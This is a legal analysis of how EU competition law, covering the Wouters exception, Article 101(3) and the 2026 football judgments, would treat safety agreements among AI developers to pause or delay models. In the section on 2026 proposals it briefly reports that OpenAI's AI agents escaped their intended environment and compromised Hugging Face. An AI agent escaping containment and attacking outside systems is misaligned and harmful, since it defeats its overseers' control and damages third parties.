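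Article 101 is best read as requiring real control over access, which often accompanies dominance but can exist without it. No case from *MOTOE* to *Super League* tested this distinction, because in all of them newcomers could not realistically enter the market without the body's approval.

It is less clear what the Court requires of a body that does not compete with those it regulates. The conflict of interest in paragraph 133 of *Super League* arises because the regulator carries on the same business as the applicant. When the Court classified the skating union's rules, it also described an association that was active on the market (*ISU*, paragraphs 130 and 131). These passages suggest that the requirements apply only to regulators that are also competitors.

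Paragraph 126 of *ISU*, however, implies that a power created by an association's decision needs limits even if the association does no business on the market. The Court wrote there that limits are needed "a fortiori", meaning "all the more", if the association also does business on the market. This makes sense if the association's members compete with the applicant, because the association then has the same conflict of interest through them. A taxi owners' association may run no taxis, but its members vote on its decisions and lose customers whenever it admits a new firm.

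If neither the body nor its members have a commercial stake in the decision, the conflict-of-interest argument largely no longer applies. Competitors that agree to follow such a body's decisions can still infringe Article 101, but a court would have less reason to presume harm just because criteria are missing. The body would still be wise to adopt the framework, because a refusal is much easier to defend as necessary and proportionate if it follows a published standard.

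The requirements also apply outside sport, since much of their detail comes from a case about accountants, and Vedder expects the Court's reading of Article 101 in *ISU* to have implications beyond sports organisations. The Court held in *ISU*, which concerned a skating union based in Switzerland, that a body cannot avoid the requirements by basing itself outside the EU (paragraph 189).

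## What the exception still covers

The Wouters exception can still cover a rule that restricts competition through its effects but has no anticompetitive object. Between April and July 2026, the Court of Justice explained in three football cases who may rely on the exception, whom their rules may affect and what they must prove. *CD Tondela* concerned the Portuguese clubs' agreement not to hire certain players, *ROGON* concerned German rules for players' agents, and *RRC Sports* concerned FIFA's worldwide rules for agents.

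### The conditions since July 2026

*Super League* listed three conditions. The Court has since divided the part about necessity and proportionality into separate steps. The current version appears in paragraphs 36 to 38 of the *ROGON* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-428/23* (2026):

1. The rule pursues a legitimate objective in the public interest that is not in itself anticompetitive.
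2. The rule is suitable, meaning that it can achieve that objective.
3. The rule is necessary, meaning that no other measure would be as effective while restricting competition less.
4. The rule is proportionate in the strict sense, meaning that its restrictive effects are not excessive in view of the objective. It fails this step if it eliminates all competition on the market.

Suppose an association of diving schools forbids its members to take beginners below 20 metres. A 30-metre limit would restrict the schools less. But if more beginners were hurt at that depth, it would not be equally effective, and the 20-metre limit would still be necessary. If closer supervision at 30 metres prevented as many accidents, the 20-metre limit would fail the necessity test.

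The objective must not be purely economic. FIFA defended its rules for agents partly as a remedy for anomalies in the market, such as clients knowing too little about fees. *European Court of Justice Marks Pathway for Sports Associations’ Governance* (Batchelor, Terra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Court did not accept this as a public-interest objective (*RRC Sports*, paragraph 184). The Court did accept setting minimum professional and ethical standards, protecting inexperienced players and keeping squads stable during a season (paragraphs 187 to 189). A collective safety rule meant to prevent accidents should therefore pass this step. If developers adopted a rule mainly to spare themselves the cost of racing to release new models, a court might well treat the aim as economic.

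To be suitable, a rule must also pursue its objective consistently. The Court decided *CONI* on the same day as *RRC Sports*. It concerned two former Juventus directors whom the Italian football federation had banned for 24 months over false accounts, and it was decided under free movement law, not the Wouters exception. According to White & Case's *Three football cases before the CJEU*, the Court told the Italian judges to check whether the federation's rules pursued their objective consistently and systematically (paragraph 77). The Court applied the same requirement in *RRC Sports* to reject one of FIFA's rules.

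Whoever relies on the exception must prove every condition with "convincing arguments and evidence" (*CD Tondela*, paragraph 94). This is harder to do than it was in *Wouters*, where the Court did not examine whether milder precautions would have been enough. A court that followed *ROGON* would have to examine that.

The Portuguese clubs may find necessity the hardest condition to prove. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted their objective in principle (paragraphs 96 and 97). But the Portuguese court had already doubted that the pact was necessary and proportionate, and the Court of Justice told it to examine suitability, necessity and strict proportionality in depth (paragraph 99). The text the league announced had no end date, although the clubs needed stable squads only until the last match. A ban that expired with the season would have protected the remaining matches equally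 well and restricted players less.

### Who may rely on the exception

In *CD Tondela*, the Court held in paragraph 95 that the exception applies to any conduct by which an association "and that association's member undertakings coordinate amongst themselves", whatever form the coordination takes. It rejected the argument of the Portuguese competition authority and the European Commission that only a rule adopted by an association can qualify. The clubs could therefore invoke the exception even though they had made the pact themselves and the league had, at most, endorsed it.

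The Court was describing coordination that involves an association. It did not decide whether competitors can rely on the exception when they agree directly with one another, without an association.

The wording of the case law gives good grounds for thinking that they can. Since *Wouters*, the Court's general statement of the exception has referred to agreements between undertakings as well as decisions of associations. In paragraphs 36 and 39 of *ROGON*, the Court added concerted practices, which require no formal decision. Also, none of the four conditions depends on who wrote the rule.

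However, the Court's formal answer in *CD Tondela* covers clubs acting "in collaboration with the national sporting association concerned". The Court also distinguished the clubs' pact from an association's own rules (paragraphs 70 and 71). It drew this distinction when discussing the object of the pact, but a court could still use it to deny private agreements the exception.

The exception therefore arguably covers a bare agreement between firms, but not clearly. AI developers could reduce the risk of falling outside it by adopting a collective safety rule through an industry body, or at least with its participation. They would still have to prove that the rule meets all four conditions.

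### Rules that affect outsiders

The German football federation (DFB) brings together 27 associations with more than 25,000 clubs. Under rules it introduced in 2015, clubs and players may use only agents who have registered and submitted to the football authorities' rules. Agents may not earn commission on the transfer of a minor or take a share of what a club later earns by selling a player they brought to it. The federation also requires disclosure of agents' fees.

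These rules are addressed to clubs and players, but they also burden agents, who do not belong to the federation. Two agencies and the founder of one of them sued. The Frankfurt courts ruled partly for each side, and the German Federal Court of Justice then asked whether the exception can cover rules of this kind at all. Some legal scholars thought the exception could not extend to non-members on markets outside the sporting competition, while others thought it could if the rules had some material link to the competition.

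The Court of Justice took the conditions one at a time and found that a rule's impact on outsiders does not by itself give the rule an anticompetitive object, rule out a legitimate aim, prove that milder means exist or make the effects disproportionate (paragraphs 51 to 55). A federation may need to regulate the whole "ecosystem" around its sport, because clubs, players and agents all depend on attractive matches (paragraphs 58 and 59). Although the Court did not say so, the result also fits *Wouters*, where the Dutch Bar's ban affected accountants, who were not its members.

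The Court held only that an effect on outsiders is not enough to establish an anticompetitive object, and it left the German court to examine the object of the rules in the case (paragraphs 48 and 62). Batchelor and colleagues go further and infer that rules on outside services are not restrictions by object if they are intended to maintain sporting standards or competitive balance.

The remarks about an ecosystem rely on features of football, and the Court's formal answer mentions only sports federations. But paragraph 56 states in general terms that nothing in the case law limits the exception to rules that affect only an association's own members. An association in another industry could make the same argument if it showed why its aim required it to regulate outsiders. For example, an AI industry body might let its members buy security audits only from firms that meet a standard, which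 would affect auditors much as the German rules affect agents.

The Federal Court of Justice also asked whether each provision must satisfy the conditions separately. The Court replied that provisions with different aims or effects need separate examination, but that judges should not split up provisions that are inseparable or merely support one another (paragraphs 67 and 68). How closely a provision relates to the sport does not decide the matter (paragraph 69). A federation therefore need not justify a registration form separately from the registration duty it serves, but it cannot avoid scrutiny of a harmful provision by placing it in an otherwise reasonable code.

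### FIFA's rules for agents, one by one

In December 2022 FIFA adopted its Football Agent Regulations, which apply to international transfers. An agent and his company asked the Regional Court in Mainz to stop FIFA from applying 13 provisions to them. In 2023 FIFA suspended some of the regulations worldwide pending the Court of Justice's ruling.

The judgment of 16 July 2026 was mixed. FIFA welcomed what it called the Court's support for key elements of the regulations, while Football Legal's *RRC Sports* (2026) began with the finding that certain articles are incompatible with EU competition law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-209/23* (2026), states that the Mainz court must ultimately assess whether the rules infringe the cartel prohibition or are justified.

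Agents need a FIFA licence, which FIFA refuses to people with convictions for certain offences or serious disciplinary penalties. *The FIFA Football Agent Regulations under scrutiny by the Court of Justice* (Withers, 2026) reports that the Court did not regard this as a restriction by object, provided that FIFA applies transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Those are among the framework requirements from *Super League*. The bar on people with past penalties also restricts the freedom to provide services, so FIFA must justify it under the rules on that freedom too.

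FIFA caps an agent's fee at a percentage of the client's annual pay or of the transfer fee. Although the Court had treated minimum fees for lawyers as price fixing, it found that this cap was not a restriction by object, because the ceiling varies with the value of the deal and leaves agents room to compete on price and quality. It also found the cap suitable for protecting clients from conflicts of interest. For instance, an agent who stands to earn a huge commission may push a player towards the wrong club.

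The Mainz court must still check whether a less restrictive measure would work equally well (White & Case cite paragraphs 192 to 195), so *El TJUE y el Reglamento sobre Agentes de Fútbol* (Chaparro Yedro) is premature in describing the fee limits as validated. The Court's classification is also generous to FIFA, because clubs buy agents' services and, in paragraph 42 of *CD Tondela*, the Court gave the joint fixing of purchase prices as an example of anticompetitive conduct. Unlike a minimum fee, a ceiling lets agents undercut one another, but it also stops clubs from outbidding one another for a good agent.

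**Representing several parties.** An agent may not act for both the selling club and the player, or for both clubs, in the same transfer, but may act for the player and the buying club if both expressly consent. The Court found no restriction by object and accepted that the rule can prevent conflicts of interest. The Mainz court must decide whether disclosure or informed consent would also be enough in the situations the rule prohibits.

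Suppose an agent arranges a four-year contract for a player and is due a fee in yearly instalments. Under one of the fee rules, if the player changes clubs after two years, the agent loses the remaining instalments, even if he no longer represents the player and had nothing to do with the move. The Court called this rule arbitrary and found that it restricted competition by object (paragraph 137). Withers notes that Advocate General Emiliou had assessed the fee rules together and by their effects, whereas the Court separated this one from the rest. The way a court groups provisions can therefore decide the result. The Court's reasoning is open to the objection, raised by Rantos in *ISU*, that a rule can go further than it should without having an anticompetitive object.

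Under FIFA's rule, if a client has an exclusive contract with one agent, other agents may approach him only in the last two months of that contract. The current agent may negotiate a renewal at any time. The Court found a restriction by object because the rule gives the current agent an unjustified advantage (paragraph 158). The exception was therefore unavailable, but the Court explained that the rule would have failed the exception's conditions anyway. FIFA said it wanted to give players a clear period in which to choose an agent, yet it exempted the agent most likely to influence that choice (paragraphs 212 and 213).

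**Disclosure.** FIFA may in principle require agents to upload information so that it can check whether they follow the rules. But the exception does not cover Article 19(e) of the regulations, which provides for the release of details of every transaction involving agents, including fees. The Court thought anonymised figures would be enough (paragraphs 216 to 218). Chaparro Yedro adds that full disclosure would show agents what their competitors earn. A rule that satisfies the exception can still be unlawful for another reason. The Court accepted that a duty to publish every penalty, however minor or old, could be justified under competition law, but held that it breaches EU data protection law.

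Macfarlanes' *ROGON, RRC Sports and the football ecosystem* treats both the loss of unpaid fees and the limit on approaches as directly incompatible with the cartel prohibition, but the press release describes only the limit on approaches that way. The difference is probably because the Court also ruled out an exemption under Article 101(3) for that limit (paragraph 233), while FIFA can still try to obtain one for the rule on unpaid fees.

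Rules that escape Article 101(1) may still have to comply with Article 102. The Court held that FIFA can be dominant on the market for agents' services because it regulates, supervises and punishes there, even though it does not trade as an agent (paragraphs 241 to 244). FIFA would abuse that position if it used its powers to steer competition in the economic interest of clubs and leagues (paragraph 265). It could also abuse it if a reasonably capable federation would have chosen rules that worked equally well and harmed agents significantly less (paragraph 273). Batchelor and colleagues attribute a finding of dominance to *ROGON* as well, but that case concerned only Article 101(1).

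This only partly answers whether a body can be dominant on a market where it does no business, because FIFA does business in other markets. A body with no economic activity of its own would fall outside Article 102, as the Dutch Bar did in *Wouters*.

### Rules made with public authority

Some rules need no exception because competition law for undertakings does not apply to them. The Federal Court of Justice had observed that, outside sport, the exception had so far protected professional bodies with regulatory powers conferred by law. The Court of Justice distinguished two situations within that description. If a body truly exercises public power, it does not act as an association of undertakings, and its binding rules fall outside Article 101 (*ROGON*, paragraphs 30 and 31). The exception is for rules that Article 101 would otherwise catch.

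Under paragraph 29, a body can qualify in two ways. It can exercise powers typical of a public authority, or a Member State can expressly give it regulatory power, provided the body is required to act in the general public interest and the State keeps effective control. For both, the Court cited *Lietuvos notarų rūmai*, its January 2024 judgment on Lithuanian notaries. The notaries' chamber did not qualify in that case. Its decisions standardised how notaries calculated their fees within an official scale, and the Court classified those decisions as a restriction by object, which it could do only if Article 101 applied.

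If a transport ministry set safety criteria in law, told a harbour association to write detailed mooring rules and kept the power to change them, those rules would probably be public measures. If the ministry merely welcomed rules the association had written for its own reasons, Article 101 would apply. The German federation had no public power to rely on. At the hearing, the German Government said the legislature had never expressly authorised the federation to regulate agents (paragraph 33).

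Even after delegating, the State must also ensure that the body does not undermine the competition rules by inducing businesses to engage voluntarily in anticompetitive behaviour (paragraph 30).

A body that lacks public power can still use the exception. FIFA had no mandate from any public authority, but White & Case report that the Court still allowed it to pursue public-interest objectives. FIFA has to justify the rules themselves, whereas a body with delegated power has to show where its power comes from and who controls it. Developers who adopted AI safety rules with government encouragement would be in FIFA's position unless the State had given them the power to make those rules and kept control over it.

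### Has the Court loosened its position?

White & Case sees a "more clement" attitude to sports bodies and a preference for judging their rules by their effects. Macfarlanes writes more cautiously that *ROGON* and *RRC Sports* "incrementally extend" the exception. Batchelor and colleagues see no change in the Court's approach to restrictions by object.

Macfarlanes describes the exception's reach accurately. The Court has confirmed that clubs may invoke the exception for a pact made with their league, which was a gain for the clubs because the Commission had opposed it. The Court has also confirmed that the exception can cover rules affecting outsiders and that the objective need not concern the running of competitions.

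The conditions are no easier to meet than before. The Court still excludes restrictions by object and still requires the party relying on the exception to prove that it applies, including that no milder measure would be equally effective. It has also made clear that economic aims cannot justify a restriction under the exception.

If the Court has become more lenient, it is mainly in how it decides whether a restriction is anticompetitive by object. In *CD Tondela* it let context count in favour of an agreement that looked anticompetitive, and in *RRC Sports* it did not treat a cap on fees as price fixing by object. Comparing these cases with *Super League* exaggerates the change. FIFA and UEFA lost in 2023 because they had unlimited power to exclude their own competitors. The agent rules in *RRC Sports* were detailed and written down, and FIFA did not compete with agents.

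*Diarra* is a closer comparison because it also concerned FIFA's regulation of transfers. The Court found a restriction by object in that case in 2024, and used similar reasoning in 2026 when it rejected the loss of unpaid fees. It accepted that FIFA may regulate the market but was still willing to condemn individual provisions.

The Court did not finally uphold any of the disputed rules under the exception in 2026. The Portuguese and German courts still had to decide whether the football bodies' evidence was good enough.

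## Article 101(3) as the remaining defence

Article 101(3) is the only defence left under Article 101 for a restriction by object, such as FIFA's rule on agents' unpaid instalments. It is also available for a restriction by effect that fails the Wouters conditions (*Super League*, paragraph 189).

### The four conditions

In paragraph 190 of *Super League*, the CJEU set out four conditions, and a rule must meet all of them:

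1. **Efficiency gains.** The rule improves the production or distribution of goods or services, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. **A fair share for users.** Users receive an equitable part of the profit from those gains.
3. **Indispensability.** The rule contains no restriction that the gains do not require.
4. **Remaining competition.** The rule does not let the parties eliminate all effective competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

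The parties must prove all four conditions with convincing arguments and evidence. If their evidence requires an answer and the other side does not refute it, a court may find that they have met their burden of proof (paragraph 191). They need only prove the gains and the users' share with a "sufficient degree of probability" (paragraph 190).

Advantages for the parties themselves do not count as efficiency gains. Two dairies that stop competing for each other's customers may have steadier incomes, but nobody else benefits. If they share a bottling plant and waste less milk, that is an objective gain. They must then establish its size and show that it makes up for the harm to competition (paragraph 192).

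Paragraph 196 matters most to anyone defending a rule by its purpose. The Court accepted that football's approval rules might serve good ends such as keeping competitions open and merit-based and redistributing money within the sport. But these aims, "however laudable they may be", do not release FIFA and UEFA from proving genuine, quantifiable gains that compensate for the harm to competition. A federation that says its rules support amateur football would therefore have to show, for instance, how much money reaches amateur clubs because of the rules and what that money achieves, then weigh this against what clubs, players and spectators lose when rival competitions cannot start.

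Monti (2024), in *EU competition law after the Grand Chamber’s December 2023 sports trilogy*, identifies a problem with this defence. An authority that proves a restriction by object does not have to measure the resulting harm, so the parties may have to show that their gains outweigh an unmeasured harm. They can estimate the harm themselves, and paragraph 191 helps them if the other side does not contest the estimate, but they then have to assess both the harm and the gains.

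The fair share must reach "all users, be they traders, intermediate consumers or end consumers" in the markets concerned (paragraph 193). If a restriction by object affects several categories of users, the court has to examine whether it benefits each of them (paragraph 194). For the football rules, the Court listed national associations, professional and amateur clubs, players, young players and spectators (paragraph 195).

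To test indispensability, a court compares the rule with realistic alternatives. The rule fails if a less restrictive measure would bring the same gains. If the alternatives restrict competition just as much, the court may not reject the rule merely because it prefers one of them (paragraph 197).

For the condition on remaining competition, a court examines both quantitative and qualitative aspects of competition in the market. A large combined market share suggests that the parties could eliminate competition, but the court also considers whether the rule leaves open other forms of competition or other routes into the market (paragraph 198). A sector's special features can affect the assessment of any of the four conditions if they are decisive for the outcome (paragraph 200).

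Under Article 102, a dominant undertaking can similarly justify its conduct by showing that the conduct was objectively necessary, or that it was needed for efficiency gains that outweigh the harm and that it left effective competition in place (paragraphs 201 to 204). The undertaking bears the same burden of proof, and the efficiency defence fails if it does not meet every condition (paragraphs 205 to 208).

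### Guidance from *Royal Antwerp*

In *Royal Antwerp* the Court applied the same conditions to the home-grown quotas. The quotas could bring a gain by leading clubs to train more young players and so compete harder through training. Monti reads paragraph 130 as requiring benefits for clubs, players and the public. He writes that the benefit to the public depends on whether people prefer to watch matches with home-grown players. The quotas help players who count as home-grown but make others less attractive to clubs.

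The Court left it to the Brussels judges to compare the quotas with less restrictive measures, including training requirements in club licences, financial incentives and direct compensation for clubs that pay for training.

The same judgment requires less proof under the free movement rules. In paragraph 145, the Court accepted that quotas may be justified if they create "real and significant incentives" to recruit and train young players, even if nobody can quantify in advance how much recruitment and training will increase. Evidence that is sufficient under Article 45 may therefore fail under Article 101(3). The Brussels court did not have to address this difference in October 2026, because it upheld the quotas without needing an exemption.

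Monti also describes a "catch 22" for rules that restrict both competition and free movement. Article 101(3) requires an economic benefit, but a purely economic aim cannot justify a restriction of free movement, so an argument that succeeds on one point might defeat the party on the other. This would be a serious problem for a rule with only one benefit, but a quota can both make training more efficient and serve an educational purpose. Its defenders can rely on the efficiency benefit under Article 101(3) and the educational purpose under free movement law.

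### Why the exemption is harder to obtain than the exception

The Court called the conditions of Article 101(3) "more stringent" than those of the Wouters exception but did not explain why. According to Monti, they are more stringent because the exemption has extra requirements and the parties need much more evidence to meet them. Comparing the conditions one by one largely confirms this, with one qualification.

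The *Wouters* exception requires a public-interest objective that is not purely economic, whereas Article 101(3) requires an efficiency gain of a certain size. Article 101(3) is wider in this respect, because lower costs or faster innovation can support a defence under it but not under *Wouters*. Monti sees some order in this division, which places efficiency under Article 101(3) and other public interests under *Wouters*. But he objects that the Court has confirmed the narrow view of Article 101(3) that the Commission advocated in 2004, contrary to decades of the Commission's own practice.

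Under this division, a rule that restricts competition by object may have no defence if it protects something important but hard to value in money.

Unlike Article 101(3), the Wouters exception does not require that users receive a fair share of the benefits, so the Dutch Bar never had to show what clients gained in return for losing joint firms. The two defences are most alike on necessity, because both now require a comparison with less restrictive measures.

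The two tests differ more in the final balance. Under the exception, the restrictive effects must not be excessive in view of the objective, so a court can give great weight to a grave danger without quantifying it, whereas under Article 101(3) the gains must make up for the harm to competition. Article 101(3) also has a tighter limit on eliminating competition. A rule loses the exception only if it eliminates all competition on the market, but it loses the exemption even if it lets the parties eliminate competition for just a substantial part of the products. Monti doubts that the exception should have an absolute limit, since a public interest might occasionally require a rule that leaves no competition. He would have courts examine necessity more closely as the restriction becomes more severe.

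To obtain an exemption, the diving schools that keep beginners above 20 metres would have to show that they need the limit to prevent accidents, and also that their customers gain more from the avoided accidents than they lose in choice or through higher prices. They could probably do this, because the limit protects the same beginners who lose the deeper dives.

### Harm to people who do not buy the product

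AI safety rules may protect people who are not the developer's customers. An AI agent that deletes a company's records harms a customer, but if criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the patients may never have bought anything from the developer.

Avoiding either kind of harm could count as an efficiency gain. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors (the Horizontal Guidelines) define efficiencies broadly enough to include better products and less polluting production (section 9.4.1). That chapter concerns sustainability agreements and does not mention AI safety. But its open-ended list of sustainability objectives includes social as well as environmental aims, so developers could at least argue by analogy.

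Giving users a fair share of the benefits is the harder condition to meet. The Court's word "users" covers more than buyers, since it includes amateur clubs and young players, who need not buy anything from FIFA or UEFA. But they take part in the sector that the rules affect, whereas a patient in an attacked hospital has no such connection with the market for AI models. The Court also used the word to identify who must benefit from the rules, and did not suggest that benefits to outsiders can offset users' losses.

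The European Commission comes closer to an answer in section 9.4.3 of the Guidelines, which distinguishes three kinds of benefit:

- Individual use value comes from using the product, as when vegetables taste better or an AI agent does not delete its owner's files.
- Individual non-use value arises when customers care about the effects on others and would pay for them. Some people buy a washing liquid because it pollutes less water, and a company might pay more for a model that criminals find harder to misuse. Customer surveys can measure this, but the parties may not project their own preferences onto customers.
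- Collective benefits reach a wider section of society whether or not customers value them. They count only if the customers substantially overlap with the beneficiaries, and only to the extent that the customers themselves benefit.

The Guidelines illustrate collective benefits with fuel and cotton. Drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air, so that benefit can count. People who buy clothes made from sustainable cotton usually live far from the fields where farmers use less water and fertiliser, so the environmental benefit probably does not count unless the buyers are willing to pay for it.

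The benefits of preventing accidents and misuse therefore count in part. If a large share of the population uses a model, its customers are among the likely victims of an attack on hospitals or payment systems. The Guidelines include indirect customers, so people who buy software built on the model can count too. The argument is much weaker for a specialised model sold to a few hundred laboratories. If a safety rule for that model prevented an epidemic, almost all the people it saved would be outside the market, and their benefit would not count.

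Colangelo (2024) concludes that the Commission cautiously kept to its traditional approach while considering broader forms of benefit. Even this may go further than the Court would. When the data do not allow a quantitative analysis, the Guidelines accept other evidence of a clearly identifiable benefit, whereas paragraph 196 of *Super League* requires quantifiable gains. Under the Guidelines, the overall effect on consumers in the market need only be neutral, while paragraphs 193 and 194 of the judgment refer to a positive effect on all users and on each category of user. The Commission adopted the Guidelines six months before the judgment, and they do not bind the Court, so developers would be safer preparing their evidence for the Court's stricter wording.

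### An example with invented figures

Suppose that developers with 70% of the EU market for general-purpose AI models agree to spend 60 days testing each new model before they release it. They have 90 million customers, about a fifth of the EU's population. Each developer releases one major model a year, and customers value the new model at €4 a month more than the old one. The delay then costs each customer about €8 a year, or €720 million in total.

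Suppose also that, without the delay, one of these releases might enable a major incident, such as an attack on payment systems, that causes €40 billion of damage spread evenly over the population. The extra testing would prevent half of such incidents. If the yearly chance of an incident without the delay is 10%, the expected harm avoided is 10% × ½ × €40 billion, or €2 billion a year. A fifth of that, €400 million, benefits the developers' customers.

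We assume for now that the agreement needs an exemption and that all 60 days of joint testing are indispensable. The table varies the chance of an incident.

| Yearly chance of an incident without the delay | Expected harm avoided for everyone | Part that benefits customers | Customers' loss from the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €200 million | €40 million | €720 million |
| 3.6% | €720 million | €144 million | €720 million |
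| 10% | €2,000 million | €400 million | €720 million |
| 18% | €3,600 million | €720 million | €720 million |
| 25% | €5,000 million | €1,000 million | €720 million |

As the chance of an incident falls, the fair share for users is the first condition to fail. Below 18%, customers lose more from the delay than they gain in safety, so the agreement would not qualify for the exemption, even though the population as a whole still benefits until the chance drops to 3.6%. Below 3.6%, the efficiency gains are too small even if a court counts everyone who benefits.

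Gaining more customers would not lower the 18% threshold. Each customer loses €8, and each resident's share of the damage that testing could prevent is about €44, so a customer breaks even when the chance of an incident is 8/44, or about 18%. A larger customer base makes it easier to prove that customers and beneficiaries overlap, but more people then bear the cost of the delay.

The threshold is very sensitive to the other assumptions. Changing one at a time gives these results:

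- If the incident would cause €400 billion of damage, the threshold falls to 1.8%.
- If a third of the prevented incidents would have happened anyway, through a developer outside the agreement, it rises to 27%.
- If the agreement also weakens competition so that customers pay €1 a month more all year, it rises to 45%.
- If testing prevents only one incident in ten, it rises to 90%.

The difference between the Court's wording and the Guidelines can matter just as much. Suppose the developers also supply 100,000 small software firms, each of which would lose €1,000 from the delay and €5,000 in an incident. These firms break even only if the chance of an incident is 40%. If a court looks at the overall effect on all customers, as under the Guidelines, including these firms raises the threshold only from 18% to about 19%, but if paragraph 194 requires a benefit for every category of users, the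 threshold is 40%.

Without the assumption about indispensability, the agreement could fail regardless of the figures. If some developers finish their tests in 20 days but must wait another 40, a rule that let them release a model once it had passed would bring the same gain with less delay. The developers would also have to explain why they could not each test alone. They could rely on section 9.4.2 of the Guidelines, under which cooperation may be necessary if the first company to act would bear costs that its rivals avoid. This argument is weaker if the law already requires the tests, since in the European Commission's view companies do not need a restrictive agreement to comply with a legal duty. They may need one to reach a substantially higher standard, or to reach the goal faster or at lower cost.

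The agreement would probably leave enough competition. A combined share of 70% counts against the developers, but rivals with 30% of the market remain free to release models at any time, and the parties still compete on price and quality. Under the Guidelines, even an agreement covering a whole industry can meet this condition if the parties continue to compete vigorously on at least one important parameter (section 9.4.4).

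In a real case, the developers might fail before the court considered whether consumers receive a fair share, because they would have to substantiate the figures in the table. They could measure the cost of a delay from what customers pay for newer models. The chance of a major incident is much harder to establish, especially if nothing similar has happened before, and a small change in that estimate could decide the case.

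It is also unclear what counts as the gain that the developers must show to be sufficiently probable. If the gain is avoiding an actual disaster, no rule against rare disasters could qualify, because the disaster would probably not have happened anyway. If the gain is a lower risk, the developers need to show only that testing probably reduces the expected damage, and by how much. The second reading makes more sense, since people pay for fire doors in buildings that will probably never burn. *Super League* does not settle the point, so developers would do well to present the gain as a measured reduction in risk.

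## Agreements among AI developers to delay or limit models

The 60-day testing agreement is hypothetical, but in 2026 leading AI companies and their employees began to call for a slowdown in AI development. They argued mostly about US law, but Article 101 would also apply to any agreement they made that could restrict competition in the EU.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that competitive pressure keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems help build better ones. The blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted a way to coordinate later and were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

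Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing view among developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A company that pauses on its own does not infringe Article 101, because an infringement requires some form of collaboration.

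On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Amodei saw a problem under US antitrust law and wanted the US government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said he would not support one because the companies could use it to collude.

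Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies broke US antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

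On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The reported steps are internal controls, outside audits and board committees (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). None of these limits how fast a company may develop its models.

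### No EU ruling, and mixed signals from the Commission

No EU court has ruled on a joint pause, a cap on training compute (the computing power used to train a model), an agreed release delay or a promise to withhold a capability. In early autumn 2026, the newsroom of the European Commission's competition department listed no decision or guidance on safety agreements among AI developers. Classifying such agreements therefore means reasoning by analogy from cases in other industries.

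The Commission's leaders have taken different positions. On 16 September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the European Parliament that she would invite the main AI laboratories to discuss how to support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (quoted in The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). She said that if the people developing the technology thought it was time to slow down, the EU should think so too (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*, 2026).

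Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, spoke in New York the next day. The extract published by the European Commission is about keeping markets open and stopping large technology companies from extending their dominance into AI. According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, the EU's top antitrust enforcer said that competition in AI reduces risk, and a senior US official wanted to hear more about safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

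Neither speech gives developers legal protection. The Court of Justice found that Irish beef processors' plan to cut capacity was a restriction by object, even though a government-backed study supported it. Support from the Commission's president would not bind national courts either. A US waiver would give the companies no protection from EU competition law. The nearest EU equivalent is Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, which lets the Commission decide on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, if the EU's public interest requires it.

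### Have the companies agreed on anything?

Article 101 applies even without a signed contract, and it also covers looser concerted practices. Making an agreement public does not shield it from Article 101 either. In *CD Tondela*, the league announced the clubs' pact in a press release.

The public statements of 12 September would be a weak basis for an EU competition case. The heads of the companies endorsed a slowdown, but the press reports contain no date, threshold or duration from which a company could predict what the others would do. The legal risk would be much greater if the heads met and assured one another that no company would start a larger training run before the spring.

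### The case for a restriction by object

Article 101(1)(b) lists agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" as an example of prohibited conduct. A joint pause limits technical development, and a cap on training compute also limits investment. Agreeing to delay a release or withhold a capability limits what the companies supply to the market. An agreement can match an example in the Treaty without being harmful enough to restrict competition by object. But in paragraph 54 of *CD Tondela*, the Court relied on another example in the list, the sharing of sources of supply, to explain why no-poach agreements are suspect. A court could use point (b) in the same way against a pause.

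*Beef Industry* is the closest judgment. The processors agreed to keep capacity off the market, much as AI developers who pause together would agree to hold back future models, which competition would otherwise push them to release. The Californian plaintiffs make the same point under US law when they object that progress would be slower than under competition. Under *Beef Industry*, the developers' good intentions and the pause's short duration could count only towards an exemption.

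The Commission has also treated a limit on technical development as a restriction by object, even though nobody fixed prices or shared out customers. In July 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The carmakers settled, so no court reviewed that classification. The carmakers held back an improvement that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would hold back a product they consider dangerous. That difference would matter a great deal under the Wouters exception, but much less in classifying the agreement, where good intentions are not decisive.

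### The case against

Developers can point out that a pause would affect the market differently from the beef plan, in which processors paid rivals to leave the industry and made it hard for anyone to replace them. A six-month pause would leave every AI developer in the market, and they would continue to compete on price and service for their existing models while it lasted.

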